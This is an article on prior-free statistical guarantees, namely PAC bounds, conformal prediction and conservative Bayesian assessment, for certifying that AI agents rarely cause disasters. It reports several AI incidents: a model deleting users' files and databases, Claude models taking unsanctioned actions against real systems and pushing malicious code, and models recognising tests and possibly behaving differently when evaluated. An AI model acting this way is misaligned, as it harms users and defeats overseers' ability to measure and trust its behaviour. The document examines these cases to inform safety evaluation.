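# Prior-free guarantees for safe AI decision making

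## Priors, guarantees and the difference between them

A prior-free guarantee is a mathematical statement about how well a learning or decision-making system performs. It holds for every world in a stated class, regardless of how probable each world is. Bayesian methods instead require the designer to choose a prior, a probability distribution over hypotheses about the world, before seeing the data, and everything the system later concludes depends to some degree on that choice. Statisticians have argued about the two approaches at least since Jerzy Neyman published his theory of confidence intervals in the 1930s. The same argument arises in AI safety because the case for trusting a Bayesian agent is only as good as its prior.

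### A software agent that can destroy data

Suppose a company gives a software agent access to its servers. The agent takes 10,000 actions a year, such as editing files, running scripts and clearing out old directories. Nearly all of these are harmless or fixable, but any one might destroy data permanently, because no backup exists or because the same action wipes the backup.

OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) records that an OpenAI model deleted users' files and entire operational databases without their consent. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted by Willison (2026), explained that most often the user had switched on full access and was running the model without a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can touch. In these cases, he said, the model tried to set up a temporary folder by redefining the variable that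 points to the user's home directory, then deleted the home directory by mistake. OpenAI calls such deletions extremely rare but accepts that they shouldn't happen even in unprotected mode, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*.

"Extremely rare" has to be stated as a number. If each action independently has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying data, the company faces about a 1% chance of a loss each year. If the chance is one in 10,000, the yearly chance is 63%. A week of casual testing would probably show no failures in either case. In its GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI reports that the model oversteps the user's intent more often than its predecessor did, though at low absolute rates. For the later GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports roughly half as many flags for the more severe kinds of misbehavior, in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks.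 That is progress, but the company still needs to know the absolute rate.

### Same data, opposite decisions

A Bayesian starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of the unknown failure rate p. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data for a given value of p. For n independent trials without a failure, it is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is larger for smaller p. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling so that the total is one gives the posterior, the distribution over p after the data.

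For a rate like this, the arithmetic is easy if the prior is a beta distribution. A Beta(a, b) prior has mean a/(a + b), and after r failures in n trials it becomes Beta(a + r, b + n − r). The prior therefore has the same effect as a + b earlier trials, a of which were failures.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, consider whether a hospital should switch to a new contrast agent. The agent radiologists have long used causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, or 0.15%. None of the first 167 patients given the new agent had such a reaction.

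A uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every reaction rate as equally likely and gives a posterior mean of 1/169, or 0.59%. That is about four times the old agent's risk, so the hospital should stay with the old agent. Winkler and colleagues also try an informed prior, Beta(0.042, 27.96). Its mean equals the old agent's risk, and it gives a 95% chance that the new agent's risk is below 0.75%. With this prior, the posterior mean is 0.022%, about a seventh of the old agent's risk, so the hospital should switch.

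Neither prior is silly. The uniform prior is a textbook choice for people who don't want to prejudge the answer. But as Winkler and colleagues point out, it puts half its weight on reaction rates above 50%, which nobody familiar with contrast agents would believe.

Suppose the software agent takes 10,000 test actions and all of them are clean. With the same two priors as before, the chance that the next 10,000 actions are also clean is about 50% under the uniform prior and about 97% under the informed one. A company that requires 90% would deploy the agent under the informed prior but not under the uniform prior.

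With ordinary data, collecting more will wash out the prior, but this doesn't happen when no failure is ever observed, as with rare disasters. Both estimates of p then shrink as clean trials accumulate, but the ratio between them settles at 1/0.042, or about 24.

### An average over worlds, or every world

Write θ for a world: one complete way things might be, including the agent's true failure rate. A Bayesian assurance has the form

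> the sum over all θ of prior(θ) × P(harm in θ) is at most ε,

and a prior-free one has the form

> for every θ in the class, P(harm in θ) is at most ε.

Suppose the designer's prior puts 99.9% on a world where the agent never destroys data and 0.1% on a world where one action in a hundred does. Averaged over the prior, the expected loss is one per 100,000 actions, or a tenth of a loss per year for an agent that takes 10,000 actions a year. That may be acceptable. But if the second world is the real one, the company suffers a hundred losses a year. A guarantee over both worlds has to hold in the second one too, however small its prior probability.

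Under a useful guarantee, a single procedure does well with probability at least 1 − δ in every world in the class. The designer chooses the procedure first, the world can then be any in the class, and chance enters only through the data that world produces. In any world, unlucky data can still make the procedure fail, with probability at most δ. The order of the quantifiers matters, because a guarantee that every world has some procedure that does well in it is nearly empty. If the only copy of the accounts sits in one folder, the rule "never touch that folder" works, and some other rule works if they sit elsewhere, but the agent doesn't know which world it is in. *Probability and Statistical Inference* similarly defines a method's confidence level as its smallest success rate across all the cases considered, not its average rate.

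The lecture notes *Bayesian and Frequentist Estimation and Inference* explain that a frequentist holds the unknown quantity constant and asks what would happen under repeated measurement, while a Bayesian holds the measurement constant and asks what would happen if the unknown quantity were repeatedly redrawn from the prior. If the quantity doesn't actually come from that prior, the Bayesian assurance can fail badly. The post *Bayesian Flame* quotes a parable by the statistician Larry Wasserman in which a physicist reports thousands of Bayesian 95% intervals and later learns that only 3% of them contained the truth. His adviser replies, "I guaranteed coherence not coverage!" Coherence means that a set of beliefs obeys the rules of probability, and coverage means that the intervals contain the truth as often as claimed.

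Guarding against every possible world has drawbacks, and Winkler and colleagues show that it can even backfire. One of them had a newborn daughter who tested positive for a disorder that affects one baby in 250,000. Hers was the screening program's first positive, after about 13,000 correct negatives. With a cautious 95% upper bound on the test's false-positive rate, the chance that she was ill comes out at a little under 2%. With their own Bayesian estimate of that rate, it is about 5%. The cautious bound on the false-positive rate therefore made the illness look less likely. A bound is conservative only about the quantity it bounds, so one component's cautious safety figure may not be cautious when engineers feed it into the next calculation.

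### What "prior-free" still assumes

Much depends on the phrase "in the class". A model class is the set of hypotheses or worlds that a learner reasons over or a theorem quantifies over, and somebody has to choose it. Realizability is the assumption that the true world is in the class. For a Bayesian, it also means that the prior gives the true world positive weight. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so a hypothesis with zero prior weight stays at zero whatever the evidence. When realizability fails, statisticians call the model misspecified. For example, a designer who considers only worlds in which every action carries the same fixed risk has left out the world in which one particular mistake with the home directory causes deletions.

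Many prior-free results drop realizability but keep an assumption about how the data arise. The strongest common one is that the data are independent draws from a single distribution, so every trial has the same odds and, once those odds are known, no outcome helps predict the next. Exchangeability is weaker, requiring only that reordering the data leave their joint distribution unchanged. Cards dealt from a well-shuffled deck are exchangeable but not independent, since an ace on the first draw makes an ace on the second less likely.

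Both assumptions can fail in practice. Suppose the company tests its agent in a sandbox and then deploys it with full access. If deletions mostly happen outside the sandbox, they will cluster at the end of the combined record, so shuffling the record would change its distribution. The test and deployment results are then not exchangeable, so the theorem does not apply and 10,000 clean tests support no guarantee about deployment.

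Engineers who certify safety-critical software know this problem well. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observe that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, so other doubts now matter more, such as whether the test equipment and the check for correct output can be trusted. The assumption that tests are independent is also suspect. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) compares an assessor who assumes independence with a skeptic who allows for dependence. As clean tests pile up, the first assessor's confidence climbs toward certainty, while the skeptic's climbs more slowly, peaks and then falls toward zero. The skeptic's confidence falls because a very long clean run could also mean that the tests kept exercising the same harmless path, in which case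 they reveal little about anything new.

### A promise about the procedure, or a probability for this case

Even when every assumption holds, a prior-free guarantee usually describes a procedure before the data arrive. It does not generally give the probability that a particular answer is right once the data have been seen.

*Learning Statistics From Counterexamples* (Berger, 2024) gives a very short example of how a procedure's overall success rate can differ from its chance of being right once the data are known. Two readings each land exactly one unit above or one unit below an unknown number, with equal chance. The procedure reports their midpoint if they differ and the shared reading minus one if they agree. The answer is certain to be right when the readings differ, which happens half the time, and right half the time when they agree, so the procedure succeeds 75% of the time overall.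 Once the readings are known, though, the sensible figure is 100% if they differ and 50% if they agree.

*The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) adapts an example from the older literature in which a ten-meter submersible is lost and its rescuers get one attempt to drop a line to the hatch at its midpoint. Two bubbles rise from random points along the hull. The interval between them contains the hatch with probability 50%, since each bubble is equally likely to come from either side of the hatch. If the bubbles surface nine meters apart, they must have come from near the two ends, so the 50% interval is certain to contain the hatch. If they surface half a meter apart, only about 5% of such intervals contain it.

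When asked whether a confidence interval's stated probability applies to an interval already computed, Neyman wrote that the answer was "obviously in the negative". He held that the user decides to act as if the interval contains the true value, and that how often this policy works is what justifies it. Misreadings are still common. The review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* finds them in every population studied, including people with long experience.

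Some of these examples are peculiar. Spanos (2012), in *Revisiting the Berger location model*, asks whether another classic example is rigged. But Morey and colleagues note a milder version of the effect in Student's t interval, the standard interval for an average, where wider intervals are more likely to contain the true value.

A less strict reading than Neyman's is also defensible. Lee (2026), in *Either a Confidence Interval Covers, or It Doesn't (Or Does It?)*, points out that a patient with a positive flu test either has flu or doesn't, yet doctors sensibly speak of an 81% chance. He argues that one may do the same for a single interval, so long as one states what the probability is conditioned on. *Confidence as Forecast* (2026) allows one forecast based only on knowing that the procedure was used, and a different forecast once more details are known. This seems right, and it means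 that a safety certificate can remain true but no longer support the original forecast. A manager who knows only that an auditor used a 95% method can reasonably forecast a 95% chance that the interval covers the true value, but an engineer shouldn't make that forecast after seeing in the logs that the tests skipped every deletion command.

### Why agent designers want guarantees without a prior

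A radiologist can look at the prior Beta(0.042, 27.96) and object to it, but nobody can do that with the prior of an advanced agent that has hypotheses about people, software and the rest of the world. If the agent is a neural network, there may be no written prior, only an architecture, a training process and billions of parameters that together play a similar role.

Even a prior that has been written down can hide strong assumptions. A speaker in the dialogue *On Frequentism and Bayesian Dogma* tries to construct a neutral prior over functions from neural networks with random weights. Any particular width or depth would be arbitrary, so the speaker considers making both infinite. But infinite width gives a random process with no internal features, and infinite depth gives an output that ignores the input, so these seemingly neutral choices are strong assumptions. The other speaker adds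 that understanding a Bayesian agent requires understanding its event space, the collection of things to which it assigns probabilities, and that this space "could be weird and inscrutable". Steinhardt's 2014 essay *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* similarly complains that it is hard to see what a prior implies.

Bayesian designers have their own replies. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) recommends averaging over rival explanations. The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) hands control to a trusted mentor when acting looks risky.

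Researchers who do not want to rely on a single prior have four main kinds of tools. PAC ("probably approximately correct") bounds give a computable upper limit on a system's true error rate that holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the data. Conformal prediction turns the output of any model, accurate or not, into a set of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability, provided the data are exchangeable. Regret bounds limit how much worse an agent does than a stated comparator, such as the best fixed policy (a rule for choosing actions), in some cases for any sequence of events. Imprecise probability replaces the single prior with a set of distributions and, in its most cautious form, judges each action by its worst expected result across the set. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) applies a simple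 version to software testing, in which the assessor updates every prior that fits what is known and reports the least favorable answer.

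## PAC bounds: limiting the failure rate from independent trials

A PAC bound is an upper limit on the true error rate, calculated from a record of trials. The company with the software agent hopes for a record with no failures, and the derivation for that case takes only a few lines.

### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the unknown chance that an action destroys data, and suppose that n test actions are independent. The probability that none of them destroys data is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). If p is larger than ln(1/δ)/n, this probability is below δ.

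Now take an engineer who runs n trials and, if every one is clean, certifies that

> p ≤ ln(1/δ)/n.

If p is below the limit, her certificate is true. If p is above it, she issues a false certificate only when none of the trials fails, which has probability below δ. She doesn't have to say how likely any value of p is. At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is ln 20, or about 3, so the limit is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

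The agent's 10,000 clean test actions therefore support a failure rate limit of about 3 in 10,000. This limit is very weak, because an agent at the limit has a 95% chance of destroying something over a year of 10,000 actions. The chance of a clean year is about 50% under the uniform prior and 97% under the informed prior, while the prior-free bound guarantees only 5%.

Keeping the yearly risk to 1% requires a per-action failure rate of about one in a million. The engineer then needs about 3 million trials without a failure, or 300 years of the agent's normal work. A plan that tolerates one failure takes about 4.7 million trials. She has to choose the plan in advance, because if she starts again after each failure, she will eventually get a clean run whatever p is.

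### What counts as one trial

If the company could sample whole years of operation independently, 299 clean years would be enough, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. At 10,000 actions a year, that is 2.99 million actions, close to the 3 million trials in the calculation by actions. The two calculations agree when the actions are independent, but only the calculation by years is still valid when actions within a year are linked.

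Suppose the home directory on a few servers is set up so that the agent's cleanup script wipes it, and the agent never does harm on the rest. If the company runs a million actions on each of three servers and all are clean, it has 3 million clean actions but only three independent draws of a server. The 95% limit on the share of dangerous servers is then 63%. If it had spread the same number of clean actions over 299 randomly chosen servers, the limit would be 1%.

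Real failures do cluster like this. The AI developer Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for cases in which its Claude models broke into outside systems and found four, or one in 120 million (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). But all four occurred in cybersecurity tests built by the same partner, in which the model was told it had no internet access but had it because of a misconfiguration. In a different cybersecurity test, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran with internet access deliberately switched on, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs, or about one in five (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). Both rates are correct, but neither is much use to a company whose systems differ from those in both samples.

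### Choosing among many policies

The zero-failure bound applies to one policy chosen before the test. Suppose instead that the company tests 1,000 candidate policies, each of which destroys data in 5 of every 10,000 actions. After 10,000 trials each, about seven of them will, by luck, have recorded no failures. Certifying that those policies fail at most 3 times in 10,000 would be wrong for all of them, since their true rate is 5 in 10,000.

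Hoeffding's inequality (1963) bounds the probability that an observed average strays far from its true mean. Let each of n independent trials produce a loss Xᵢ between 0 and 1, with true mean μ, and let t > 0 be a margin of error. For any s > 0, the observed mean falls short of μ by at least t exactly when exp(s Σ(μ − Xᵢ)) is at least exp(snt). By Markov's inequality, the probability that a nonnegative quantity reaches a given positive level is at most its mean divided by that level. Because the trials are independent, the mean of exp(s Σ(μ − Xᵢ)) is a product of n factors, one per trial. Each factor is at most exp(s²/8) because the losses lie between 0 and 1. The probability of a shortfall of at least t is therefore at most exp(ns²/8 − snt). This bound is smallest at s = 4t, where it equals exp(−2nt²).

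The union bound then covers the selection. The chance that at least one of N policies looks too good by t is at most the sum of the separate chances, N exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ gives

> t = √(ln(N/δ) / 2n).

With N = 1,000, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 0.022. With 95% confidence, every policy's true loss is at most its observed loss plus 0.022, including the one the company picks for its good record. The policies can share the same test cases, since the union bound doesn't require their results to be independent of one another.

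Choosing among many policies adds little to the margin, which grows from 0.012 for a single policy to 0.029 for a million, because N enters only through its logarithm. The square root is a bigger problem. To certify a rate of one in a million with Hoeffding's inequality, the company would need about 1.5 trillion trials, compared with 3 million with the zero-failure bound. Hoeffding's inequality allows for losses that vary as widely as possible, but losses barely vary when failures are rare. For rare disasters it is better to apply the union bound directly to the zero-failure bound, which gives ln(N/δ)/n, or about 1 in 1,000 for any of the thousand policies that had no failures.

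### Tuning a threshold

More often, a company has one agent with an adjustable setting, such as a risk score above which the agent must ask a person before acting. *Learn then Test* (2021) treats choosing the setting as multiple hypothesis testing. For each setting, the null hypothesis is that its true risk exceeds a tolerated level α. The engineer computes a p-value, an upper limit on the chance of seeing so few failures if the null hypothesis were true. With Hoeffding's inequality, the p-value is exp(−2n(α − observed risk)²) whenever the observed risk is below α. The engineer certifies a setting by rejecting its null hypothesis.

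If she tests N settings and certifies one only when its p-value is at most δ/N, the chance that any unsafe setting passes is at most δ. The company can then pick whichever certified setting interrupts people least. If α is 5% and she tests 1,000 settings on 10,000 trials, a setting passes if its observed risk is at most about 2.8%.

She can do better by ranking the settings beforehand, from most to least cautious. She tests them in that order, each at the full level δ, and stops at the first one that fails. She can accept an unsafe setting only if the first unsafe one in the ranking passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. The cutoff rises to about 3.8%. A poor ranking makes her stop early, but the guarantee still holds. It also doesn't require the risk to rise or fall steadily with the setting.

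Conformal risk control, a related method, bounds the expected loss instead of giving a bound that holds with high probability. High-confidence policy improvement applies a similar test before an agent replaces its current policy.

### A prior that is allowed to be wrong

The union bound treats all N policies alike and is useless when there are infinitely many. PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, let the designer favor some policies in advance. She fixes a distribution P over policies before seeing the data. After seeing the data, she chooses any other distribution Q and draws the agent's policy from it. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q at once,

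> R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n].

Here R(Q) is the true average loss under Q, and R̂(Q) is the observed average loss. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(Q‖P), measures how much Q differs from P. If Q puts all its weight on one policy, the divergence equals log(1/p), where p is the weight P gives that policy.

The proof uses the prior P only as a set of weights over policies, not as a belief. For any policy h, the quantity exp(2n(R(h) − R̂(h))²) has a mean of at most 2√n over the random data. Because this holds for every policy, it also holds for the average weighted by P. By Markov's inequality, that average is below 2√n/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. The last step replaces the average under P with an average under Q, which adds a KL(Q‖P) term to the bound. The only requirement on P is that the designer fixes it without looking at these n trials.

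A bad P therefore loosens the bound but never makes it false. With 10,000 trials and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.021 if P puts half its weight on the policy the company ends up using, and 0.038 if P puts one part in a billion on it. If P puts no weight on that policy, the margin is infinite, so the company learns nothing but isn't misled. By contrast, a Bayesian who gives the true hypothesis no weight can become confident in a false one. PAC-Bayes in this form is too loose for rare disasters, since even a margin of 0.021 is thousands of times larger than the rate the company needs to certify.

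### How much reliability testing can establish

Aviation engineers faced this difficulty long before AI developers did. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so observing a single failure would take, on average, 1.14 million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000.

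Fixing bugs during testing doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the debugging records of six programs and found that exposing the last bug that had to be fixed would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. A fix can also add a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that the only apparent way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the software for a long time afterward without a failure. An AI company that retrains its agent every month faces the same problem, because each new version starts with no failure-free trials of its own.

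Littlewood and Strigini also show that Bayesian methods do not remove the need for long testing when the assessor has no useful prior knowledge. After a failure-free run of any length, such an assessor gives the software a 50% chance of surviving another run of the same length. To conclude that the median time to failure is a billion hours, the assessor must therefore observe a billion hours without failure. Bayesian and classical answers usually agree to within a factor of ten unless the assessor starts with very strong beliefs.

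The limit this argument sets depends on the system and on how much testing someone can pay for, as Littlewood and Strigini say in their 2011 retrospective. They reject the common reading that the limit is fixed, for example at one failure in 10,000 demands. Butler and Finelli's figures support this. A flight controller takes in ten or more inputs a second, but a system that receives one input a month, and can process each in a tenth of a second, would need only 16 days of testing. The company's agent also acts infrequently, taking little more than one action an hour. If a simulated action takes ten seconds, 100 copies can complete 3 million in three and a half days.

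### Using only part of a prior

An assessor can draw stronger conclusions from testing if she also uses other evidence, such as a formal check of a guard that blocks deletion commands. She could include this evidence through a full prior, but that would also commit her to many details that nobody can defend. In conservative Bayesian inference, she specifies only the beliefs she can justify, then reports the worst result across all priors consistent with them.

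Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply this to self-driving cars. The assessor states one belief, that with probability θ the failure rate is at most some ambitious target ε. She wants to claim that the rate is at most a less demanding limit p. After n clean trials, her confidence in the claim is at least

> θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

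The worst prior puts its favorable weight exactly at ε, where clean trials support it least, and its unfavorable weight just above p, where clean trials do least to rule it out. For the software agent, let p be one in a million and ε one in 10 million. An assessor who starts out 90% sure of the target (θ = 0.9) needs about 830,000 clean trials to reach 95% confidence. One who starts out 50% sure needs 3.3 million, slightly more than with the prior-free bound. Zhao and colleagues stress that "95% confidence" means something different in the two methods. In the Bayesian method it is a probability that depends on θ, and if θ is too high the result can be badly wrong.

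The same approach can settle whether to deploy the agent after only 10,000 clean tests. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* gives a formula for the worst-case chance of another clean run. If the assessor is 90% sure before testing that the agent cannot destroy data, the chance that the next 10,000 actions will be clean is at least 97%. If she is only 50% sure, it is at least 83%. In the 90% case, the worst prior puts the remaining 10% on a failure rate of roughly one in 14,000. The clean tests would make a much higher rate unlikely, and a much lower one would add little risk over the next 10,000 actions. A company that requires a 90% chance of a clean run can deploy if it was at least 67% sure before testing that the agent was flawless. The uniform and informed priors led to opposite decisions, and this method reduces the disagreement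 to one number, the prior probability that the agent is flawless.

To estimate that number, Zhao and colleagues suggest asking what share of similar systems, verified in a similar way, proved free of safety faults after long use. A short track record supports only limited confidence. In Littlewood and Strigini's calculation, an assessor who starts with no knowledge of a development method and then sees it succeed n times out of n should give it a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding again, or 92% after ten successes. For frontier AI agents, no one has ten comparable systems known to be free of safety faults.

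The method also usually assumes independent trials, and small departures from independence can change its results considerably. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends it to correlated tests, where the worst prior depends on whether the failures were consecutive.

### Rare failures of language models

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, apply the exact version of the zero-failure bound to language models. They fix one prompt, sample answers and count the harmful ones. With a budget of 1,000 tokens (the word fragments a model generates one at a time), they saw no harmful answers, yet the upper limits on the rate of harmful answers ranged from 3.8% to 28.4%. The unit of sampling again explains the high limits. Each trial is a whole answer, and 1,000 tokens yielded only about 11 to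 95 answers (inferred from the limits).

Their main contribution is a lower limit on the same probability. The possible answers form a tree that branches at each token, and the model supplies the probability of every branch. Once part of an answer is harmful, any continuation counts as harmful too. A program can search for harmful branches by any method and add up their probabilities. The total never exceeds the true probability of harm, so the limit needs no confidence level. For a question about robbing banks, one small model gave a harmful answer with probability at least 1.3 in a million, as judged by the researchers' safety check. This refutes a claim that the probability is at most one in a million for that prompt. A low total would not show that the model is safe, because the search may have missed harmful branches.

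Other researchers give up the guarantee and aim for better estimates. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure how likely each test query is to produce the bad behavior, even when it didn't do so in the test. They convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, implies that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. Extending the line from the ten highest scores gives a forecast for a much larger deployment. Their misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. But the method relies on the tail keeping its shape beyond the data, and their forecasts of the single riskiest query were too low 34% of the time.

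A different approach is to break a rare event into less rare steps. If a model reaches a bad output through six stages, each with a one-in-ten chance given the one before, an estimator can measure the six chances separately and multiply them to get one in a million. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses such a decomposition and introduces scoring rules for judging how accurate rare-probability estimates are. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, repeatedly shift sampling toward partial answers that look more likely to end badly. Both methods make testing more efficient, but neither makes the test queries more like deployment queries. Jones and colleagues explicitly assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution.

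### When the model suspects a test

That assumption is especially doubtful for a model that can tell it is being tested. In one of the pre-release tests behind AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026).

A simple calculation shows what this could do to a safety certificate. Suppose the agent recognizes a share a of its tests and behaves perfectly in those, but otherwise fails at its deployment rate p. Its failure rate in testing is (1 − a)p, so n clean tests limit p only to

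> ln(1/δ) / ((1 − a)n).

If a is 96%, the limit is 25 times weaker, so the 3 million clean trials limit the yearly risk to 22% instead of the intended 1%. If the agent recognizes every test, no number of trials can limit the risk. The clean record looks the same whatever a is, so the company can't use it to estimate a.

The 96% figure is probably too high a value for a, because it counts how often the model considered the possibility, which need not change its behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a measure closer to what the calculation requires. Anthropic's investigators used interpretability tools on Mythos 5.2 and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts. If the model behaved perfectly in all of those cases and normally in the rest, the yearly limit would rise only to about 1.7%. But cheema complains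 that Anthropic says almost nothing about how far awareness changes behavior, or in which direction. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

Tests could understate or overstate the danger. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a deceptive model could appear harmless in evaluations and act differently once deployed. But Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues re-created the AISI incident in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026) and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. Believing that nothing is real can make a model more reckless, in which case tests would overstate the danger. The model also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Newer models behaved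 better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

Models also tend to suspect a test most often where a guarantee matters most. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that an earlier model suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts overall, but more often in scenarios such as resisting shutdown. The institute wants developers to rely less on tests before release and more on staged deployment with live monitoring. This makes statistical sense because current use is the best sample of future use, at least until users or their tasks change. A vendor with 3,600 customers like the company would collect 3 million real actions in a month,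 but any failure it observed would already have destroyed a customer's data.

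## Conformal prediction and the decisions built on it

A PAC bound gives one figure for a whole system. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed from the late 1990s, gives each new case its own set of possible outcomes. The set contains the true outcome with a chosen probability. This guarantee covers predictions, but the company with the software agent has to decide what the agent may do. Much recent research therefore studies how to act on a prediction set.

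### From a score to a prediction set

Suppose a separate monitor model forecasts the result of each command before the agent runs it. It divides its probability among four outcomes: no damage, damage that backups can repair, an outage, and permanent data loss. The engineer has no particular reason to trust these probabilities. Split conformal prediction, the most common version of the method, turns them into sets of outcomes she can rely on.

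She starts with a score that is high when a forecast was bad, such as one minus the probability the monitor gave to what actually happened. She computes this score for a calibration set of 99 past commands with known results, which she kept out of the monitor's training. If she tolerates a miss rate α of 10%, her threshold is the 90th smallest of the 99 scores. The prediction set for a new command then contains every outcome whose score would be at or below the threshold.

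If the threshold is 0.85, the set includes every outcome to which the monitor assigns a probability of at least 15%. For a command with forecasts of 70%, 20%, 6% and 4% for the four outcomes, the set is "no damage or repairable damage".

The proof of coverage uses only the ranks of the scores. There are 100 scores in total, the 99 calibration scores and the score of the new command's true outcome, which the engineer doesn't yet know. If the 100 cases are exchangeable and no scores tie, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The set contains the true outcome exactly when the new score is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration score. This happens when the new score's rank is 90 or lower, which has probability 90 in 100. The proof still holds if the monitor is bad, but the scores and the threshold will then be high and the sets too large to be of much use.

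For n calibration cases, the threshold is the kth smallest score, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. If no scores are tied, the coverage is k/(n + 1). Rounding up adds less than one, so the coverage is at least 1 − α and below 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). With n = 99 and α = 0.1, these limits are 0.90 and 0.91.

High coverage takes a lot of data. If α is 0.001 and the engineer has fewer than 999 calibration cases, k is larger than n, so she has no kth score to use. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that the threshold is then infinite and the set contains every outcome, so coverage holds trivially. A finite threshold for a miss rate of one in a million requires at least 999,999 cases. The coverage guarantee also assumes that calibration and new commands stay exchangeable. This assumption fails if the agent's own actions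 change what it encounters next, or if the environment drifts. Adaptive conformal inference responds to drift by moving the threshold after each hit or miss.

### An unlucky calibration set

The 90% figure is an average over both calibration sets and new commands. But the engineer calibrates once and uses the same threshold for thousands of commands. If her 99 calibration commands happened to be easy to forecast, the threshold is too low every time she uses it. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) questions the clinical relevance of the standard guarantee for this reason. With independent cases and no ties, the true coverage has a standard deviation of about three percentage points across calibration sets of 99, and it is below 85% for about 6% of those sets.

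Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, provides a remedy in the form of a PAC bound. If the engineer calibrates for a miss rate ε on n independent cases, then with probability at least 1 − δ her true miss rate is at most

> ε + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

With 10,000 cases and δ = 0.05, the extra term is 0.012. This is the same margin as for testing a single policy, because both come from Hoeffding's inequality. For small samples, Vovk's exact binomial version is much better. If the engineer uses the 95th smallest of her 99 scores instead of the 90th, her coverage is at least 90% for about 97% of calibration sets.

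### Conformal risk control

A miss is only one kind of loss, and some misses matter more than others. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the method to any loss that has an upper limit B and never rises as the system becomes more cautious. Let λ be the agent's caution setting, where a higher λ means that it holds more commands for review. For each of n calibration commands, the engineer works out the loss at every setting. She then picks the smallest λ for which

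> (n × average observed loss at λ + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on the next command is then at most α.

The B in the formula stands for the next command's loss, which is assumed to be the largest possible. To see why this is enough, suppose the engineer could also see the next command's loss at every setting, and let λ′ be the smallest setting at which the average loss over all n + 1 commands is at most α. Her actual choice is at least as cautious as λ′, since she assumed the worst about the command she couldn't see. Shuffling the commands doesn't change λ′, and by exchangeability each is equally likely to be the new one. The new command's expected loss at λ′ therefore equals the average over all n + 1, which is at most α. Extra caution can't raise the loss, so the bound also holds at the setting she chose. If the loss is one for a miss and zero otherwise, the procedure is the same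 as split conformal prediction, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) also shows.

The method is only slightly more cautious than its guarantee requires. Angelopoulos and colleagues tuned a program that marks polyps in images of the gut so that it would miss at most 10% of polyp pixels on average. With 1,000 calibration images, it missed an average of 9.87% over 1,000 random splits of the data, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. *Learn then Test* gives a stronger guarantee about the particular setting the engineer ends up with, but requires a wider safety margin.

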